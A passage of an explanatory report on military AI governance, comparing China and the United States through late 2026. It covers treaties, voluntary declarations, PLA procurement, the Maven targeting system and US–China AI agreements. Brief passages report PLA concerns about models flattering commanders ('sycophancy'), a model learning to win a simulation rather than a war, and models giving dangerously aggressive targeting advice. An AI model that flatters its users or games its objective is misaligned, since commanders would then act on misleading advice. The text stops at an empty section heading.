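Dong mentioned outer space alongside AI, but China has offered no draft treaty on military AI comparable to the one it proposed with Russia in 2008 against weapons in space. In 2025, the UN General Assembly voted 123–52 to urge work on an updated version of the space treaty.

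### The voluntary texts

Outside the UN, two overlapping efforts have produced non-binding lists of good practice. Unlike the Geneva draft, these cover military AI in general, including its use in logistics, intelligence and target recommendations.

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and published a revised version that November. Governments that endorse it say that they will, among other things:

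- review the legality of military AI
- have senior officials oversee its most consequential uses
- train the people who operate it
- test systems for the specific uses they are meant for
- keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia had not. An early version said that people should stay in control of all actions critical to decisions about nuclear weapons, but the revised version dropped that sentence. Much of what remains is standard engineering practice, which makes it easy to support. It is still useful, because an army that tested each system for its intended use would catch some of the failures described earlier. But the declaration has no reporting system, so nobody can tell which of the 58 states do this testing.

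The other effort is a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM, which the Netherlands and South Korea started. About 60 states, including both China and the United States, supported its first text, the 2023 call to action from The Hague. It was the only REAIM text that both countries supported, and it mostly invited governments to develop national strategies and keep talking. At the summit, China's representative repeated that countries should not seek absolute military advantage through AI and should work through the UN.

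The Seoul summit in September 2024 produced a more detailed Blueprint for Action, which 61 states supported at the time, including the United States. China declined, and its foreign ministry said only that it had explained its principles and would remain open and constructive. China's stated dislike of rules written by blocs of countries seems to explain the refusal better than the blueprint's sentence on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, which press reports highlighted. That sentence probably doesn't explain the refusal by itself, because China accepted similar language with the United States two months later. Russia, which the hosts had not invited to the summit in The Hague, has made the same complaint about blocs more bluntly, calling such summits non-inclusive.

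In February 2026 a third summit met in A Coruña, Spain. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries present supported its declaration, a set of 20 principles that included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and clear chains of command. China and the United States, the two most important military AI powers, did not support it. The American refusal is consistent with the Trump administration's votes at the UN.

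Most governments seem to want to discuss military AI, but far fewer seem willing to promise anything about it, especially since Washington lost interest. Although the number of supporters fell from about 60 to 35, 167 countries had voted for the UN resolution on military AI two months earlier. Voting for a meeting carries almost no risk for a government, whereas endorsing 20 principles may annoy an ally or give critics something to quote.

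One newer forum has kept both powers involved. In summer 2026 the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, a research body in Geneva, set up a centre on AI, peace and security with money from all five recognised nuclear powers, including China. In October the institute announced that the centre would run a forum on military AI, and it began work on voluntary guidelines for companies, according to the Associated Press report *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (ABC News, 2026). The institute's director, Robin Geiss, was vague about what the forum would do, but it offers a place for the kind of dialogue Dong described.

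### General AI governance

The larger projects for governing AI mostly exclude military AI. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess AI's risks and benefits, and a Global Dialogue in which governments discuss how to manage them. The founding resolution limits both to non-military AI. Even so, the United States voted in February 2026 against appointing the panel's members. Although the panel has no mandate to study weapons, it may publish findings that armed forces can use, such as evidence on how often models fail.

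Governments are also divided over civilian AI. On 25 November 2026, another UN committee voted 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, to approve a draft affirming the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI, after objections from the United States and the European Union, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The signers included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not China or the United States, The Next Web reported. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. These promises are not specific to armed forces but could affect them indirectly, since Anthropic's model was reportedly running inside the US military's Maven system. The call sets no deadlines and no common limits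 on risk.

Two days after the Geneva conference ended, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. Some headlines in September had wrongly attributed a call for independent oversight to Dong. Guterres's appeal concerned AI in general. He had already separately demanded a binding agreement on autonomous weapons, with a 2026 deadline. He leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will have to pursue both requests.

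### Who accepts what

| Instrument | Legal force | What it requires | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customary laws of war | Binding on all states | Distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack | Bound | Bound |
| Article 36 of Additional Protocol I | Binding on parties | Legal review of new weapons | Bound | Not a party; reviews weapons as policy |
| CCW decision of November 2026 | Mandate for talks; no limits on weapons | Elaborate an instrument on autonomous weapons by 2028, by consensus | Did not block it | Did not block it, but opposed binding rules |
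| UN resolutions on autonomous weapons, 2023–25 | Recommendations | Reports, consultations and progress in the CCW | Abstained | For in 2023 and 2024, against in 2025 |
| UN resolutions on military AI, 2024–25 | Recommendations | Exchanges of views | For in 2024, almost certainly for in 2025 | For in 2024, against in 2025 |
| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, 2025 | Recommendation | Human control and oversight of nuclear command systems | Did not vote against | Against |
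| Political Declaration, 2023 | Voluntary | Legal review, testing, training and senior oversight | Has not joined | Wrote and endorsed it |
| REAIM call to action, 2023 | Voluntary | National strategies and further discussion | Joined | Joined |
| REAIM blueprint, 2024 | Voluntary | More detailed principles, including human control over nuclear use | Declined | Joined |
| REAIM declaration, 2026 | Voluntary | 20 principles, including human responsibility for weapons | Declined | Declined |
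| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Advisory; non-military AI only | Assessments and discussion | Supports a central UN role | Voted against appointing the panel |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Voluntary; not specific to armed forces | Outside testing and incident alerts | Did not sign | Did not sign |

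## How do the Chinese and American armed forces use AI?

No treaty deals specifically with military AI, so each armed force sets most of the limits on its own use. The American armed forces have already used AI to help choose targets in a major war. China's are ordering and testing AI for a very wide range of tasks, but there is little public evidence of what ordinary units can use today. The difference is partly due to China not having fought a large war since 1979, so nobody has seen how its military software performs in combat.

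### What each side wants from AI

PLA writers divide the military's modernisation into overlapping stages. *Mechanisation* meant acquiring modern vehicles, ships and aircraft, and *informatisation* meant connecting them through networks. The current goal is *intelligentised warfare*, in which AI analyses the data from those networks so that commanders can decide faster and strike more precisely.

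In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) connect this goal with the PLA's theory of "system destruction warfare", which aims to paralyse an opponent by hitting the few things it can't do without, such as sensors, communication links and command posts. If a fleet of 20 ships depended on two satellites and one command ship for its targeting data, for example, the PLA would rather disable those three than fight all 20 ships. Finding them would mean sorting through far more images and radio signals than officers could read, and the PLA wants AI to do that sorting. Probasco and colleagues think AI also appeals to the PLA because its leaders don't trust their own officers to make good decisions.

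The closest American equivalent is a strategy memorandum issued on 9 January by the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. It aims to accelerate "America's Military AI Dominance". According to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight, the department is to become an "AI-first" force built around seven leading projects. These include Swarm Forge, which tests new ways of fighting with AI, and Agent Network, which develops AI agents for planning and running battles, including strikes. GenAI.mil, also among the seven, gives chatbots to the department's three million personnel.

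The memorandum emphasises speed. The department wants new commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows AI down, according to GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. "Speed wins; speed dominates," the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said in a speech, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He told the department's AI office to measure how quickly each project reached its users and to report at least monthly.

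Thirty days is very little time to test a model for a task like recommending targets, where mistakes may show up only in unusual conditions. But an outdated model can also get people killed, so there are good reasons to hurry. The strategy explicitly says that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that don't reliably do what their users intend.

### What the PLA is ordering

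The best public evidence about the PLA's plans comes from its own shopping lists. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests to suppliers that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They picked these out of a larger set with keywords and a language model, then read many of them by hand, concentrating on command, intelligence and targeting. The PLA had asked for, among other things:

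- software that reads news and social media to predict unrest and political crises
- a system for controlling more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles
- programs that combine sonar, radar, satellite and video data to find ships, submarines and camouflaged soldiers
- algorithms that work out a satellite's orbit and which way it is facing
- a deepfake generator that draws on material in at least ten languages
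- programs that estimate the damage from a strike using pictures taken by drones.

Most of the targeting requests were for systems to find, identify and track targets, rather than to choose a weapon or attack. These are mainly decision-support systems, so China's proposed ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons would not affect them.

The requests look like experiments. Most had small budgets, many allowed only three to six months, and none was for a major weapon. The collection has large gaps, since it leaves out secret purchases, and Probasco and colleagues left robots and autonomous vehicles for later studies. Some of the space requests may involve ordinary orbital calculations instead of AI. Outsiders can't easily check the quotations, because the original documents are no longer online and the study doesn't identify them individually.

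The total depends heavily on what counts as AI. For *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025), Datenna, a company that sells data on China, searched more than 850,000 PLA procurement records from 2020 onwards for two Chinese words meaning "smart" and "intelligence". It flagged 1,617 tenders, about one in 500. CSET's definition is much broader and includes data collection and specialised chips. Neither number alone is a sound basis for concluding that the PLA is buying a lot of AI or very little.

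### From a tender to a working system

A tender shows that somebody in the PLA wants a product, and a contract shows that a supplier has agreed to provide it. Neither shows that the product works, that soldiers have trained with it, or that it would keep working under jamming.

There is solid evidence of contracts. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024, which went to 1,560 organisations. (Dividing this by the 9,000 requests would not give a success rate, because the PLA may publish several documents about one purchase, or none about the result.)

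Evidence of prototypes comes largely from displays. The Decoder reported that the PLA showed underwater drones, robotic ground vehicles and combat aircraft meant to fly beside piloted jets at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) reports a claim by CETC, a state-owned electronics company, that one person can control a swarm of 96 drones. CETC engineers said on state television that the drones could finish a mission together "even with zero signal". The institute finds this somewhat credible because Chinese civilian companies make similar claims. But engineers' statements about their own product on state television are weak evidence, and drones that fly in formation over a test range may do much worse under enemy fire.

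There is even less evidence of routine use. Probasco and colleagues say they can't tell whether the requests led to working products. In a March 2026 essay for *Foreign Affairs*, the same three researchers argued that the PLA's AI drive is further along than most observers assume. They may be right, but their published data are much stronger evidence of broad experimentation than of finished capability.

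### What American forces are using

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. It has since grown into the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds. The Pentagon's AI office, CDAO, describes the system as a platform that combines sensor data and detects objects in real time.

Maven covers most of the work that leads up to a strike. It takes in data from satellites, drones and other sensors, and image-recognition software marks possible targets. Staff see these on a shared map alongside older intelligence and can propose them as targets. The software can then suggest which aircraft or weapon to use and send the proposal to a commander for approval. A language model such as Anthropic's Claude can summarise reports or answer questions about them.

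Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, and press reports say it recommended the school in Minab as a target. Maven may have found some targets and only scheduled attacks on others, since the armed forces probably had files on many Iranian sites years before the war. The Pentagon has not published how many targets Maven proposed, how many of its proposals people rejected, or how many strikes were mistakes. The number of strikes shows that Maven can help forces attack quickly, but without those figures it is hard to judge how well anyone checked the targets.

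The Pentagon may want AI to do more. It has revised its targeting doctrine, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik, which cited Western media reports of an internal document. Under current rules humans initiate actions, but the new text reportedly describes future systems in which AI initiates them under human control, and says that the speed of future wars might require fully autonomous systems. Sputnik has an interest in making American plans sound alarming, so its account needs better confirmation, though it does fit the January strategy.

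The United States is also spending heavily on drones. Robotics Press' *Weekly Intelligence Roundup* (2026), a trade digest, put the Pentagon's planned autonomous warfare budget for 2027 at $54 billion, a 24,000% increase. That implies a previous budget of about $225 million, so much of the increase probably consists of older programmes moved under a new heading and spending that Congress had yet to approve. On 30 September, two weeks after Dong's speech, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

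The Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command did not yet exist in early December. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo that calls for nominating a commander by 7 January and starting initial operations by 1 October 2027. Such a command needs legislation, though according to the memo the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not act. Despite its name, the command covers uncrewed systems in general, including many that are not autonomous weapons because a person picks each target by remote control.

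### Who supplies the software

Large state companies and defence institutes remain the PLA's main AI suppliers, holding 11 of the top 15 places in CSET's contract data. But there are also many smaller newcomers. Of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, CSET classed nearly three-quarters as nontraditional vendors. Together these vendors won 764 contracts, or about three each.

The PLA also wants commercial language models, especially those of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of procurement documents over about six months for tools based on its models. In a report published by BusinessWorld, Reuters found a dozen tenders naming DeepSeek and one naming Alibaba's Qwen, but could not verify all the documents Cheung and Lau had seen. Both counts are small compared with the PLA's total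 purchases.

McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe three PLA requests involving DeepSeek. In August 2025, one unit asked for a system to do mostly office work, including translating text, writing documents, analysing flight paths and comparing images. The other two requests were much closer to combat. One was for DeepSeek to help command a group of uncrewed vehicles, and the other, from a unit in Anhui province, was for a cyber training ground linked to DeepSeek, with "intelligent attack" among its functions.

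None of these tenders shows that DeepSeek itself worked with the PLA. The company publishes its models for anyone to download, so a contractor can adapt one without the company's permission. The PLA can use foreign models the same way. Recorded Future (2025), an American security company, judged it very likely that the PLA has used models from Meta and OpenAI as well as Chinese ones for intelligence work.

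The Pentagon relies more on suppliers that keep control of their models, and in 2026 this led to an open dispute. In January the department adopted a policy requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their products. Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. In early March the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a step it had never taken against an American firm. A federal court in San Francisco found that this looked like retaliation, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend the designation. Government agencies, including the Pentagon, were still using a newer Anthropic model later that month.

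The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and military law should decide how the armed forces fight, and that a company shouldn't be able to veto an operation. The worry is reasonable, because a supplier could endanger soldiers by switching off a model during a battle. In June President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that requires contracts to bar vendors from disabling critical systems without federal approval, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026).

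Anthropic's main argument about weapons is that today's models are not reliable enough to choose and attack targets by themselves. An "any lawful use" standard doesn't address this problem, because no law specifically bans autonomous weapons and most of the Pentagon's own restrictions are policies it can rewrite. Anthropic's contract terms were one of the few limits the department could not change alone, but they were a weak limit, since another supplier could take the work on different terms. A ban on fully autonomous weapons also would not have kept Claude out of Maven, where people approve the strikes.

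### Doubts inside the PLA

Chinese officers and researchers write quite openly about what might go wrong with AI. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* reviewed 59 Chinese articles from 2020–22 that complained about data, sensors and networks and questioned whether soldiers could trust AI. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 100 earlier and later pieces from 16 journals and newspapers. It found growing recognition that connecting AI to existing forces would be hard and could create new weak points for an enemy to attack.

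A lack of data is a particular problem for the PLA, which has little experience of war. Simulations can fill part of the gap, though a model may then learn to win the simulation instead of a war. PLA researchers see an AI "command brain" that could help run a whole battle as a distant prospect, according to the National Bureau of Asian Research's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*. They expect simpler uses first. One example in NDU Press (2025) is a commander asking a language model about similar wars in history.

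Lim (2026) argues in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* that Xi's purges give officers a reason to exaggerate how ready their units are, and that any decision-support system that draws on their reports will repeat the exaggeration. In more than 145,000 articles from the PLA's newspaper since 2018, Lim found many about biased training data and many about faked reports, but none that connected reports faked under political pressure with the quality of military AI. That connection would be hard to publish in a newspaper that answers to Xi's own commission, so its absence doesn't show that officers have missed it. The problem is limited to systems that rely on human reports, and an inflated readiness report would hardly affect a program that finds submarines from sonar recordings.

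Chips are another obstacle. Cheung and Lau describe PLA researchers who praise DeepSeek for running on less advanced Chinese chips, such as Huawei's Ascend. But some units want American ones. McFaul and Bresnick cite a PLA laboratory that asked in May 2025 for 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which American export controls cover, to run DeepSeek and Qwen models. Sixteen chips fill about two servers, enough for research but far too few to train a leading model. McFaul and Bresnick say they have seen hundreds of requests for American-designed AI hardware since 2023 but can't tell how much of it the PLA uses.

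Trust may be the hardest obstacle. According to Cheung and Lau, researchers at a PLA artillery academy reported that DeepSeek's V3 model sometimes gave unstable or dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. The researchers also called V3 more compact than DeepSeek's R1, but the full versions are the same size, so they may have tested cut-down ones. The PLA's newspaper has warned of AI "sycophancy", in which a model gives commanders the answers they want, Liu reported in the *South China Morning Post*. This would be especially harmful in an army whose officers already have reasons to please their superiors.

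The newspaper usually answers that humans must stay in command. The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025) summarises the newspaper's preferred model as humans planning and AI executing. Lim counted 45 articles in 2018 that gave a human commander the final decision or responsibility, and 153 in 2025. Most of the increase came from the newspaper writing more about AI, as the share of articles mentioning AI that made such statements rose only from about 4.7% to 6.1%.

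Lim sees a conflict between this message and the idea that AI could make up for weak officers, but the two can coexist. If software drafts the plan and an inexperienced officer signs it, a human is still formally in charge. An officer who doesn't know enough to question the draft adds little protection, though. This also matters for China's diplomacy, because an officer's signature would satisfy most of its recent demands for human control.

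### The limits each sets on itself

The main American limit on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy from 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...", but it does not require a person to approve each strike. Developers must test weapons under realistic conditions and reduce the chance that they attack unintended targets.

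Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development begins and again before the forces receive them. Others are exempt, including certain defensive systems under human supervision, such as guns that shoot down incoming missiles. The radar-hunting munition without a radio link, described in the discussion of China's proposals, would probably need this approval. The Pentagon might avoid the requirement by arguing that an operator had already selected the group of targets and the munition was only homing in on them.

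It is hard to tell how strict the review is. In March 2019, more than six years after the directive took effect, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had needed a review so far, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). By October 2023 the department would not say which weapons had been reviewed. The 2023 rewrite of the directive was easier to follow. Breaking Defense reported that it grew from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart to guide developers through the approvals.

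The directive is now under revision. NSPM-11, signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and requires annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon appears not to have published a replacement by early December. The 2023 text therefore seems to remain in force, though the Pentagon could have issued new guidance privately.

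A revision of the directive could loosen or tighten the rules. Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth in June with concerns about changes that might shorten testing or weaken human judgement (Gallego, 2026). CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues that the chain of software leading to a strike should count as a weapon system. That could close one of the largest gaps in the current rules, because the directive barely covers a system like Maven if a person approves each target. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours a more modest update.

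Congress can also set limits that the Pentagon can't waive. *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a guide for programme managers by Courtney, a US Navy officer, contrasts the 30-day target for new models with binding requirements in the 2026 defence act. During 2026 a Senate panel approved further rules on AI and autonomous weapons, though its approval does not make them law.

China has no known public equivalent of Directive 3000.09. Its diplomatic papers set out principles and the PLA newspaper has published statements about human command, but neither specifies which weapons need approval or what tests they must pass. The PLA may well have detailed internal rules, since any large armed force needs some. But outsiders can't read them, so they can't tell whether a Chinese commander who ignored a demand for human control would be breaking an order or only departing from a public statement of principle.

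| Subject | China publishes | The United States publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | General calls for testing; some research articles on faults | Testing requirements, but few results for particular weapons |
| Legal review of weapons | Very little, although a treaty requires the reviews | The policy of reviewing weapons, but usually not the reviews |
| Human approval | Statements that commanders make final decisions | "Appropriate" human judgement; no general rule that a person approves each strike |
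| Senior approval of autonomous weapons | No known public procedure | The procedure, but not which weapons went through it |
| Use in combat | No known cases | Some official statements, but no error rates |

The United States is more open about its rules than China, and it has courts, journalists and a Congress that can demand answers. For example, GAO, which works for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), an audit of how federal agencies buy AI. But the two countries are much closer on the information that would matter most to a rival. Neither publishes how often its target-selection software is wrong, how long people spend checking it, or which systems failed their tests.

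### Is China asking others for restraint while it arms?

Dong named AI, outer space and the deep sea in the speech where he asked for rules. Probasco and colleagues found PLA requests in all three fields, including software for tracking satellites and finding submarines. In its 2025 white paper, China denied taking part in any AI arms race, but many of the requests Probasco and colleagues studied were for ways to counter American strengths. Critics can reasonably ask why other countries should take China's appeals for rules seriously.

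The usual reply is that governments often seek limits on weapons they are building. The United States and the Soviet Union were both working on missile defences when they agreed to limit them in 1972. In 1995, the year governments banned blinding lasers, a Chinese company was marketing a laser that could damage people's eyes. A country that expects its rival to build a weapon has reason both to prepare its own and to prefer that neither side has it. If it stopped alone, it would give up the advantage with no guarantee that its rival would stop too.

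This reply is good but limited. Arming before an agreement doesn't show that China is insincere, and most of what the PLA has ordered doesn't break any rule China has proposed. Submarine-finding software, for example, is not an autonomous weapon. The 96-drone swarm is a harder case, because drones that keep attacking "without human controls" after losing their signal would not meet the demand in China's older papers that people be able to suspend a weapon at any time. But the engineers' claim doesn't show that the PLA has bought such a swarm or would use it to attack that way.

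The reply is weaker when a proposal would not require its author to give anything up. The 1972 agreement limited defences that both sides were building, whereas China's proposed ban does not cover the PLA's known projects, and China's broader principles are too vague to stop them. The stronger criticism of China is therefore that it has offered to give up very little, rather than that it is arming while it talks.

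The United States has done something similar. In 2023 it asked other governments to endorse its declaration on careful testing and senior oversight of military AI. That year it also launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap drones within two years. The official in charge said that Replicator's systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons. The reply about missile defences applies here too, and the declaration had the further advantage that the United States already had a public directive covering some of the same ground.

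The Trump administration asks for fewer international rules, so the charge of inconsistency against Washington is now weaker in one respect. But the American commitments from 2023 are hard to reconcile with a board that can waive testing requirements and a 30-day target for new models. If the revised directive shortens testing or senior review, the United States would move away from standards it asked others to adopt.

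Washington also tries to restrain China more directly, through export controls on advanced chips that are meant to slow Chinese military AI while American work continues. According to DefenseScoop's (2025) account of the Pentagon's annual report on China, Chinese language models narrowed the gap with American ones during 2024, which American officials see as a reason to keep the controls. The United States is at least open about wanting an advantage, since it doesn't present the controls as a rule for everyone, but China has no reason to accept them voluntarily.

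## What have China and the United States agreed about AI?

By early December 2026 the two governments had agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, that officials would hold a dialogue on AI, and that each side could warn the other about dangerous AI incidents. According to the American account, their leaders had also agreed that a human should take part in any major military action. None of these agreements is a treaty. The nuclear commitment dates from the Biden administration, and the rest from the autumn of 2026, beginning with a summit in Washington a week after Dong's speech.

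### Geneva and the nuclear statement

President Joe Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House's National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese side. Neither government listed defence officials among its delegates.

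Afterwards the two sides published separate accounts rather than a joint text. The United States had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and China had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI. They set no date for another round, and there is no public record that one took place before Biden left office in January 2025.

The more important result came in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also said countries should develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible" manner. Both governments published these points. The second required no concession from Beijing, since Xi's 2023 initiative had used the same words. The nuclear statement was harder to reach because China had suspended nuclear arms-control talks with the United States four months earlier over American arms sales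 to Taiwan.

Like similar promises by other nuclear powers, this one covers only the final decision. Suppose an AI system combines radar and satellite data, wrongly reports with high confidence that 40 missiles are incoming, and drafts three possible responses. The leader has eight minutes to decide and picks one. The government has still kept its promise, because a human controlled the decision.

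The statement therefore doesn't cover early warning or advice on targets, and it covers conventional weapons only through the general phrase about prudence. Yet a conventional strike on a radar or command post that also serves nuclear forces could start a nuclear crisis, and the statement wouldn't limit the software that chose the target. It also doesn't define control, which leaves open whether a leader who switched on an automatic retaliation system days before an attack would have controlled the decision to retaliate.

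The United States had already promised more on its own in its 2022 nuclear policy review, which said a human would stay "in the loop" for all actions critical to *informing* the president's decision as well as carrying it out. That would cover at least some of the work of warning and advice.

The Trump administration has not disowned the Lima sentence, but it does not seem to have publicly repeated it either. In December 2025 it voted against the UN resolution on human control of nuclear command systems, though that resolution demanded much more than the Lima sentence. A defence act that Biden signed in December 2024 also makes it American policy that AI must not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires deliberate human action.

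### The summits in Beijing and Washington

Trump and Xi met in Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) listed a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" first among the results. The leaders also chartered a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. The meeting's result on AI seems to have been mostly an intention to talk. Fudan University (2026) published a favorable assessment that the meeting had helped move AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for dialogue. The specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were more doubtful about the consultation channels the two governments had just announced.

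According to Asia Times (2026), Reuters reported on 21 July that the two governments were planning an AI dialogue. Asia Times expected the September summit to cover the risks of the most advanced models and the protection of intellectual property. Chinese state media and commentators interpreted the plan as a sign that Washington feared losing the AI race. That interpretation is flattering to China, and Washington would also have reasons to want a warning when a Chinese model went wrong even if the United States were still well ahead.

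Officials held the first talks on the weekend before the summit, during a negotiation about tariffs. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as placing the talks under the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism", then in its eighth round. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, concentrated on setting up the incident channel.

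One advantage of this arrangement is that the trade negotiators meet often and have their leaders' attention, whereas the Geneva talks stopped after one meeting. But treasuries and commerce ministries have no command over weapons. Negotiating AI safety alongside tariffs and chip sales also makes it easier for either side to delay agreement on one issue to win concessions on another.

Trump showed little enthusiasm for new limits on AI. Before Xi arrived, he wrote that he would like to leave the technology "exactly where it is", according to The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026). Xi told him that the two countries could keep discussing AI's risks and benefits while working to prevent its misuse.

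Xi's visit ran from 23 to 25 September. The White House fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) describe almost the same deal:

| | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", or SI | Artificial intelligence |
| Purpose of the dialogue | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
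| Next round | "By November 2026" | In November |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI-related incidents" |
| Military use of AI | No mention in the passage on AI | No mention |

The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", which Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. Xinhua continued to use "AI", so either China didn't agree to the new term or it doesn't feel obliged to use it at home.

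This is probably harmless, since American officials now use SI for AI in general. But researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. A government that wanted to avoid sending a message could say that a fault in an ordinary target recogniser is not an "SI incident". The Chinese wording is safer because it clearly includes such a fault, at least if the channel covers armed forces.

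Neither text says that it does. The governments separately agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The summit therefore left AI and military communications on separate tracks, with no published explanation of what happens when an AI incident is also a military one.

### What happened in November

Bessent said in New York on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between "our two systems", and said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue.

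Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The article does not mention military AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that on the same day Trump dismissed the idea of worldwide AI rules.

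Bessent gave a much more specific account the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, carries three versions of the agreement from one interview:

- humans should "always be involved" in any military decision that AI makes
- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions"
- no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

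These versions would have very different effects. Taken literally, the version about any military decision might rule out guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles, which both countries would surely refuse to give up. The version about major operations would change almost nothing, because a general who orders an air campaign is a human involved in launching it, and software could then choose all 1,000 targets. The strikes on Iran would easily have met that requirement. The practical effect depends on what counts as "major" and on whether a human must approve the whole operation or each attack within it.

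China does not appear to have confirmed Bessent's account. Xi's remark about human control is compatible with it, but he was talking about AI in general, as he was in his Shanghai speech. The Shenzhen understanding may therefore be broader than the 2024 statement, but it is also less certain, because in 2024 both governments published the same commitment. At the end of November, Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

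There is no public record that the dialogue itself met in November, though officials may have met without announcing it. On 17 November EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due. On 24 November Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, published a commentary by Gilad Abiri with a caption that listed the next round as set for that month. The Korea Times had suggested in September that the promised "exchange" might simply be the leaders' own meeting, in which case the two governments met their deadline even if no specialists attended.

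No list of delegates for a November round has been published, so it is unclear who led either side or whether defence officials took part. There is also no public sign that the incident channel is working, such as a test message or a named office at each end. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### How an incident channel would work

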